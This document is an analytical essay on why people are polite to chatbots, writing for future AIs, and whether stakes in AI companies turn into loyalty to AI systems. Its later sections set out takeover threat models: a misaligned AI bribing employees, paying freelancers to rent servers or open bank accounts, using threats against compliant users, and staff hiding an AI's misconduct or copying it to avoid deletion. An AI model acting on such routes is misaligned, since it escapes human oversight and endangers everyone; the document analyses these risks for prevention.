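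*Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when prompts were threatening. The paper suggests that emotional wording may lead some systems to spend more effort on a question, but this is a guess. It also describes an earlier experiment with eight levels of politeness, in which accuracy was 76.47% at the rudest level and 75.82% at the politest.

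All these models are older than the ones most people use now, and multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about tasks that take an AI agent hours. Experts cited in IBTimes UK's *'You Should Be Nice to AI'* (2026) say that clear goals and constructive feedback matter more than politeness for agents. Searchable found that chatbots were less likely to fix a problem when the complaint contained swearing, but people may swear most about the problems that are hardest to fix.

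### Kindness to something that might have feelings

People may also be polite because they think an AI could suffer. Anthropic changed its rules in October 2026 to forbid sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. The company told CBS News that this would apply only to extreme cases of cruelty with no discernible purpose. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) explains that ordinary frustration, criticism and legitimate testing are still allowed, and that the main sanction is for Claude to end the conversation. The rule does not mention banning users, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company suspend people who break any of its rules.

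A rule like this could make sense even if nobody knows whether Claude has feelings, because following it takes users so little effort. Others defend politeness for the sake of humans. Regev (2026) argues in *Does Claude Feel The Whip?* that the case for politeness has nothing to do with the AI. Ben Wood, an analyst who spoke to TechRadar, fears that people who get used to abusing machines will treat one another worse.

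Researchers could tell these motives apart by changing the circumstances and seeing who stays polite. The table shows how one would expect someone with only one of them to behave.

| Motive | If nobody, human or AI, could ever see the chat again | If the AI certainly had no feelings | If politeness made answers worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit or manners | Stays polite | Stays polite | Probably stays polite |
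| Concern for the AI | Stays polite | Stops | Probably stays polite |
| Better answers | Stays polite | Stays polite | Stops |
| Appeasement | Stops | Stays polite | Probably stays polite |

The first column would be the easiest to test. A company could randomly offer some users a chat that it promised to delete immediately, then count how often they said "please". Surveys so far have relied on people's own explanations of their behavior.

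Those surveys suggest that appeasement accounts for a small part of everyday politeness. The 12% figure probably overstates sincere fear, because respondents could easily choose the uprising answer as a joke and saying "please" takes no effort. It could miss people who are polite mainly out of good manners but also slightly nervous, though they would be polite anyway.

### Writing for AIs to read

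Writing for future AIs takes much more effort than saying "please" to them. In January 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen announced that he had begun "writing for the AIs", according to a New Yorker passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025). Cowen reasoned that people eventually forget almost all writers, even famous ones, but AIs might not. With enough of a writer's work, an AI might model how that person thinks, and descendants or fans could talk to the model.

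In a newspaper column, Cowen advised people who want this kind of immortality to publish their thoughts on many subjects, including what upsets them and what they treasure. The Common Reader's *Is writing for AI the future of writing?* compares the ambition to that of poets such as Horace, who hoped their work would outlast bronze monuments. It adds that a superintelligence could search every library for good writers humans had overlooked.

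Gwern cares more about influence, and sees writing as a way to shape future models and pass on one's preferences. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* distinguishes three aims: teaching AIs what the writer knows, persuading them to share the writer's beliefs, and helping them recreate the writer later. Scott Alexander says in the essay that writing for AIs should in theory be among the most influential things a writer can do, but that in practice it leaves him muddled and sometimes "creeped out".

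One person's influence is likely to be small. If a model is trained on ten trillion words, someone who has published a million of them has supplied one ten-millionth of the total. Unusual ideas might have an effect out of proportion to that share, and an AI that could search the web could find a writer's work without having memorised it.

Appeasing a future superintelligence would mean, for example, praising AI in the hope of better treatment, and there is little evidence that many people do this. Cowen instead wants readers after his death, and Gwern wants future AIs to have good values. *Post-ASI Archaeology* (2025) comes closer to appeasement, because its writer spends a good deal of time building archives to stay "legible" to a superintelligence that may outlast humanity. But the archives are meant to preserve a record, not to win protection.

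### What an AI would learn from the gesture

In Future's survey, roughly five in six polite users said they were polite because it was good manners, and one in six said it was out of fear. Both groups typed the same words, so an AI that could work out their motives would learn little from the word "please" itself. It could judge how they might behave in other circumstances only from those motives.

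Courtesy towards something weak shows how a person behaves when they have nothing to gain. A superintelligence that cared about such things might value kindness to early chatbots from people who thought chatbots might suffer, but it would have less reason to value kindness from people who expected a reward. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with humans would not value either kind of kindness.

Acting out of fear could even make things worse, because a long record of nervous politeness would help an AI willing to use threats find out who gives in to them. In the blackmail formula, such a record raises p, the chance that the victim obeys. Yudkowsky advised refusing blackmail but accepting deals that benefit both sides, which leaves room for treating AIs fairly and keeping promises to them.

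Human rulers sometimes reward insincere loyalty. A dictator may want a large crowd at a rally even knowing that half the people are pretending, because its size discourages rebels. An AI trying to take power might value public praise for the same reason, but thanking a chatbot in private wouldn't discourage anyone.

Saying "please" to an AI takes almost no effort, so someone who does it out of fear loses almost nothing if the fear is unfounded. The fear would matter much more if it made them reluctant to report an AI's misconduct or to support shutting down a dangerous system.

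## Whether a stake in AI firms becomes loyalty to AI systems

Owning even a few shares can change a person's politics, and AI staff with large stakes have sometimes defended their employer fiercely. But there is no evidence that a stake in an AI company has led anyone to side with AI systems against people.

### Joining the stronger side out of fear or for gain

Scholars of international relations disagree about why states bandwagon. Stephen Walt's *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) describes it as allying with a threatening country in the hope of being spared. Bulgaria, for example, joined the Axis in March 1941 with German troops waiting across the Danube. Walt considers this risky because the state must trust in the threatening country's "continued benevolence", and he thinks states are usually safer joining others who also feel threatened. In his theory most states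 do so, and very weak ones are the most likely to bandwagon, according to Wikipedia's *Balance of threat*.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that states also join the stronger side when nobody is threatening them, because they expect to gain from it. Mussolini, for example, brought Italy into the war against France in June 1940, when Germany had almost won, because he wanted a share of the spoils.

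An engineer who joins OpenAI to escape the permanent underclass may be frightened of the future, but OpenAI attracts the engineer with pay and shares and does not threaten people who work elsewhere. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, while others worry that their skills will lose value once AI does more of the research. In summer 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI within days.

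The researchers may have had reasons other than money for these moves. Weng said being a co-founder was damaging her health. Researchers also told Axios they care about computing power, influence over what a company builds, and the freedom to work in their own way, all of which are easier to find at a leading firm.

People who join a side for gain are not very loyal to it. Italy left the war in September 1943, when Germany was losing, and declared war on its former ally a month later. An engineer who chose Anthropic because it was winning has a reason to leave when another company pulls ahead.

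Many people buy AI shares only as insurance. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck ran out. An accountant who holds a few AI shares as a hedge would be happy to see AI progress stall, because their salary is worth more than the shares. A bandwagoner wants the side they chose to win. An engineer with $20 million in Anthropic stock wants Anthropic to do well, whatever their reason for joining, and is poorly insured against its failure. If they were hedging, they would sell shares whenever the company let them.

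### From an index fund to helping a misaligned AI

The table arranges five kinds of conduct by how much harm to others a person accepts.

| Conduct | Whom or what the person is loyal to | Harm to others the person accepts | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an index fund that includes AI companies | Nobody | Almost none | A few minutes and perhaps some tax |
| Working at a frontier AI firm for the pay | The employer, while it pays well | A small part in whatever harm its models do | Salary and unvested shares |
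| Defending the firm against critics and regulation | The firm, its leaders and colleagues | Dangers that the regulation would have reduced | The same, plus friends and reputation |
| Preferring AI rule to human rule | AI systems, or intelligence in general | Everybody else's loss of control | Little, since it is only an opinion |
| Knowingly helping a misaligned AI | A particular AI system | Possibly everyone's death | Prison, or retaliation by the AI |

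People do not have to go through these stages in order. A philosopher with no investments can prefer AI rule, and most people with index funds will never work for an AI company. The biggest change is from defending a firm to preferring AI rule. A shareholder who defends Anthropic against a new law is protecting their own wealth, but they could lose that wealth if AI took control from humans, because an AI in charge might not recognise anyone's shares.

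A stake could still lead someone to make a takeover more likely without feeling any loyalty to AI. Suppose a safety rule would cut the value of an engineer's $20 million in shares by 5%, or $1 million, but would also reduce the chance of an AI takeover that made the shares worthless. If the rule reduced that chance by ten percentage points, it would save the engineer an average of $2 million, so even a completely selfish investor should support it. If it reduced the chance by two points, it would save an average of only $400,000, and the engineer would have a financial reason to oppose it. A two-point reduction is still huge for the billions of people who own no shares in the company. It is also huge for the engineer if a takeover might kill them, but people easily overlook a small chance of death when the loss of $1 million is certain.

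### What happens when people get shares at random

Investors differ from other people in age, income and much else, so comparing the two groups' opinions cannot show that investing changed anyone's views. *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017) cites a survey from the 1990s in which 66% of American investors wanted a lower capital gains tax, compared with 46% of non-investors. Some conservatives concluded that share ownership moves people to the right. When President George W. Bush proposed letting Americans invest some of their Social Security contributions, the activist Grover Norquist predicted that the plan would give the Republicans a permanent majority. Congress never passed it, so his prediction went untested.

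Two experiments have since tested the idea by giving people investments at random. Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the March 2015 election. They offered 1,036 voters shares, or vouchers to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100, and used the other 309 as a control group. Participants could trade up to a tenth of their holding each week for up to seven weeks. They answered political questions in separate surveys that seemed unrelated to the trading. When the researchers asked what the study could teach them, only one participant mentioned the election.

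The offer of shares reduced support for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks with the Palestinians, by 4 to 5 percentage points, from 36% in the control group. Support for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart the talks, rose by 4 to 6 points from 25%.

Participants do not seem to have voted only to protect their investments, even though peace talks tend to raise share prices. About a third of the group offered shares had to cash out before election day, and the effect on them was at least as strong. A $50 holding also had almost as large an effect as a $100 one. Jha and Shayo think that following the market made people more aware of what conflict costs the economy. The effect on voting intentions lasted at least a year.

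Trading also seems to have made people more trusting. CDDRL's *Trading Stocks and Trusting Others* summarises a later analysis of the Israeli experiment, in which participants who traded were about six percentage points more likely to agree that most people can be trusted. Even those who lost money became more trusting.

The second experiment, in Margalit and Shayo's *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, involved about 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never bought shares. Some received £50 to invest in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce over six weeks. Others traded with pretend money or invested in assets that followed the results of American sports teams.

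According to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, people who invested real money in companies moved to the right on questions about inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success. The shift equalled 11 to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Support for letting people invest their national insurance contributions in the stock market rose by 7.5 percentage points, from about 24%. The investors also became less keen on regulating and taxing markets, though their views on unemployment benefits did not change. Investing pretend money had no detectable effect, and neither did the sports investments, so the excitement of betting was probably not the cause.

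These are good experiments, and they suggest that buying AI shares could make people somewhat more hostile to taxes and regulation. Selling the shares might not reverse the change, since the Israelis who had cashed out voted differently too. This complicates proposals to give every citizen shares in AI companies, because the new shareholders might oppose the taxes and rules that protect people from those companies.

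AI shares could also have the opposite effect. The Israeli investors became more willing to make concessions to avoid a war that would hurt the economy. An AI catastrophe would hurt the economy much more than a war, so shareholders might care more about preventing one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether investors think of AI as an industry or as a danger to the whole economy.

Neither experiment asked about AI or gave people stakes worth millions of dollars in their own employer. The participants changed their minds about public policy, but nothing suggests that the English investors became loyal to Rolls-Royce.

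### How AI staff with stakes have behaved

The largest show of staff support for an AI company's leader came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The board belonged to OpenAI's non-profit parent, whose legal duty was to humanity, not to investors. Altman returned within days, and most of the board members left.

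The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. But OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff during 2023, and recent recruits had little to sell. Since more than nine in ten employees signed, many of them must have signed too. The board had also given only a vague explanation, which angered people who liked working for Altman. Money and loyalty both gave employees a reason to sign, so the letter is weak evidence that either one motivated them. It does show that staff were ready to leave OpenAI to stay with their colleagues and chief executive.

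OpenAI also used shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, OpenAI dropped them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. People who signed may have said nothing because they feared losing money, whatever they thought of the company.

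In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months. His shares would have begun to vest after six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

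Coxon therefore gave up future shares, not wealth he already had. Benson's estimates imply awards of $8 million to $15 million for 2026 recruits, at November's offer price. If Coxon's award was in that range and vested evenly over four years, two more months would have brought him about $1 million to $1.9 million. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he criticised just as strongly. Unvested shares give staff a reason to stay, but his OpenAI shares may have made it easier for him to leave, since people who already have money can better afford to resign.

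Two Anthropic employees who kept their jobs publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior staff were the most worried. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and both men presumably stood to gain from a high share price. A stake does not stop every employee from criticising the company, although safety researchers at a company that advertises its concern for safety can speak more freely than most.

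Coxon described another kind of loyalty, which depends less on money. He said Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but believe that no competitor would behave as responsibly, so they must get there first. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

Anthropic's leaders seem unsure how many of their staff think this way. Axios reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Dario Amodei worries about people joining for the money, but Amodei has not said so publicly. The engineer Gergely Orosz thought this an odd complaint from the company that reportedly pays the most, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*.

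Anthropic's interview question about its stock falling to zero is unlikely to settle whether a stake in an AI firm becomes loyalty to AI systems. One applicant told Axios (*Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, 2026) that the question described the company giving up its AI ambitions for safety reasons. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and anyone who prepares that carefully will know which answer to give.

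People's choices are better evidence of loyalty than what they say in interviews, but even choices can mislead. Amodei said in 2025 that many Anthropic employees had turned down Meta's huge offers and that some would not even talk to Mark Zuckerberg (reported in Fortune, 2025). This looked like loyalty at the time, but Anthropic's shares then rose so much that staying may have paid better than leaving, and some of those employees may have expected that.

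### People who want machines to take over

Some people in AI openly prefer a future in which machines are in charge. One man at a conference told Jasmine Sun that everybody there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, but he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Another influential figure told her he was much more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what happened to people next year. According to Qureshi, Sun does not think such views are common inside AI companies, but she fears they make it harder to agree on safety policy.

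Other supporters of machine succession have argued for it under their own names. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described future robots as humanity's children in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected them to work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He regarded this as a kind of success, because the robots would carry on human culture.

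Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI will inevitably succeed humanity. He argues that humanity has no single government that could prevent this, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and that they will not stop at the human level. He says the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

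That argument moves too quickly from intelligence to power. The most intelligent people in a country rarely run it, and a government that still controls the computers can deny resources to a system more intelligent than its ministers. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, and people could still have reason to delay it, as they do with death.

The writer Daniel Faggella is more selective about which machines should take over. He uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people should gladly let it decide the future of life. He thinks building a powerful AI that felt nothing would be a disaster, so he favours international cooperation to prevent a reckless race. Effective accelerationism, a less cautious movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, declared in its 2022 founding statement that it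 had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life.

Borretti cites Dean Ball, who works on policy at OpenAI, to show how common this outlook is among people who build AI. Ball compared the present to the last, brilliant stage of a dying star, in which humans achieve great things before machines become the main actors on the planet. But the passage Borretti quotes includes the words "I don't necessarily believe this", so it is poor evidence that Ball wants machines to rule.

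Money explains little of this. Moravec published his book decades before AI companies issued valuable shares, and Sutton developed his ideas over a long academic career. A few supporters do have a financial interest. Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded effective accelerationism, runs a company that designs AI chips. He would profit from fast progress but might not from rule by machines, so his business explains his dislike of regulation better than it explains his indifference to biology.

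People may instead acquire a stake in AI firms because of convictions they already hold. Someone who thinks that building humanity's successor is the most important project in history will want to work at a frontier AI firm, and will receive shares if hired. So even if a survey found more support for machine rule among rich AI employees, it would not show that their shares had caused it.

So far, people have come to side with AI systems more through talking to them than through owning shares in AI firms. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person, and said he had found it a lawyer at its request. He put his career at risk for the chatbot, and Google fired him. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some described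 the model as a friend, and few of the users can have owned any part of OpenAI.

### What a misaligned AI could offer its helpers

There is no known case of an AI company's employee knowingly helping a misaligned AI escape human control. People who join a side for gain might do so if the AI paid them enough, but the AI would have trouble making a believable offer. According to Wikisum's notes on Walt's book *The Origins of Alliances*, a powerful state must make sacrifices to convince a weaker ally that it will not turn on the ally later. An engineer can sue Anthropic for breaking a contract, but an AI that planned to overthrow the courts could not offer that protection.

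Suppose an engineer with $20 million in shares could decide whether an AI takeover succeeded, and saw a 5% chance that the AI would keep its promises afterwards. The AI would have to promise more than $400 million to outweigh the loss of the shares. An engineer with no shares would demand much less. On this reasoning, a stake in a company run by humans makes a person harder to bribe.

But if the engineer thinks the AI will win anyway, the shares are lost whatever the engineer does, and even a 5% chance of protection looks better than none. Siding with the AI would then be bandwagoning as Walt describes it, in which a weak party gives in because it sees no useful allies. A belief that resistance is hopeless is therefore more dangerous than a large shareholding, and some of the researchers Sun interviewed already believe that nobody can stop the technology.

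An AI could also avoid the problem of trust by paying in advance for small jobs. It might hire a freelancer to rent a server or open a bank account without revealing who the customer was or what the account was for. The freelancer would just be working for pay. Banks that check their customers' identities and companies that record their AI agents' spending would do more to prevent this than any test of loyalty.

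### How to tell loyalty to a firm from loyalty to its AI

The same actions usually benefit both a company and its AI. An employee who argues for releasing a new model helps both, so it is unclear from this which one the employee cares about. Their interests conflict when the company wants to restrict or shut down a system and would be worth more if it did. An employee who then hid the system's misconduct from managers, or secretly copied the system to save it from deletion, would be choosing the AI over the company and the value of their own shares.

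Even then, somebody would have to show that owning the shares helped cause it. One way would be to compare people who joined similar start-ups at about the same time but had very different luck. Engineers who joined Anthropic in 2023 became extremely rich, while most who joined Inflection did not. If the two groups had held similar views in 2023 and the Anthropic group had since become much more willing to let AI overrule humans, wealth would be a plausible reason. Working at Anthropic for three years would be another, so the comparison would need to include Anthropic staff who joined too late to receive large awards.

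An experiment like the English one would give cleaner evidence. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive £50 of either AI shares or other shares, then ask both groups about regulating AI companies and about whether AI should ever have the final say over humans. If 10% of people normally said yes to the second question, about 700 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 15% reliably, and the shares would cost £70,000 in total. If the AI shareholders became more hostile to regulation but no more willing to accept AI rule, that would suggest small stakes make people protective of AI companies but not loyal to AI systems.
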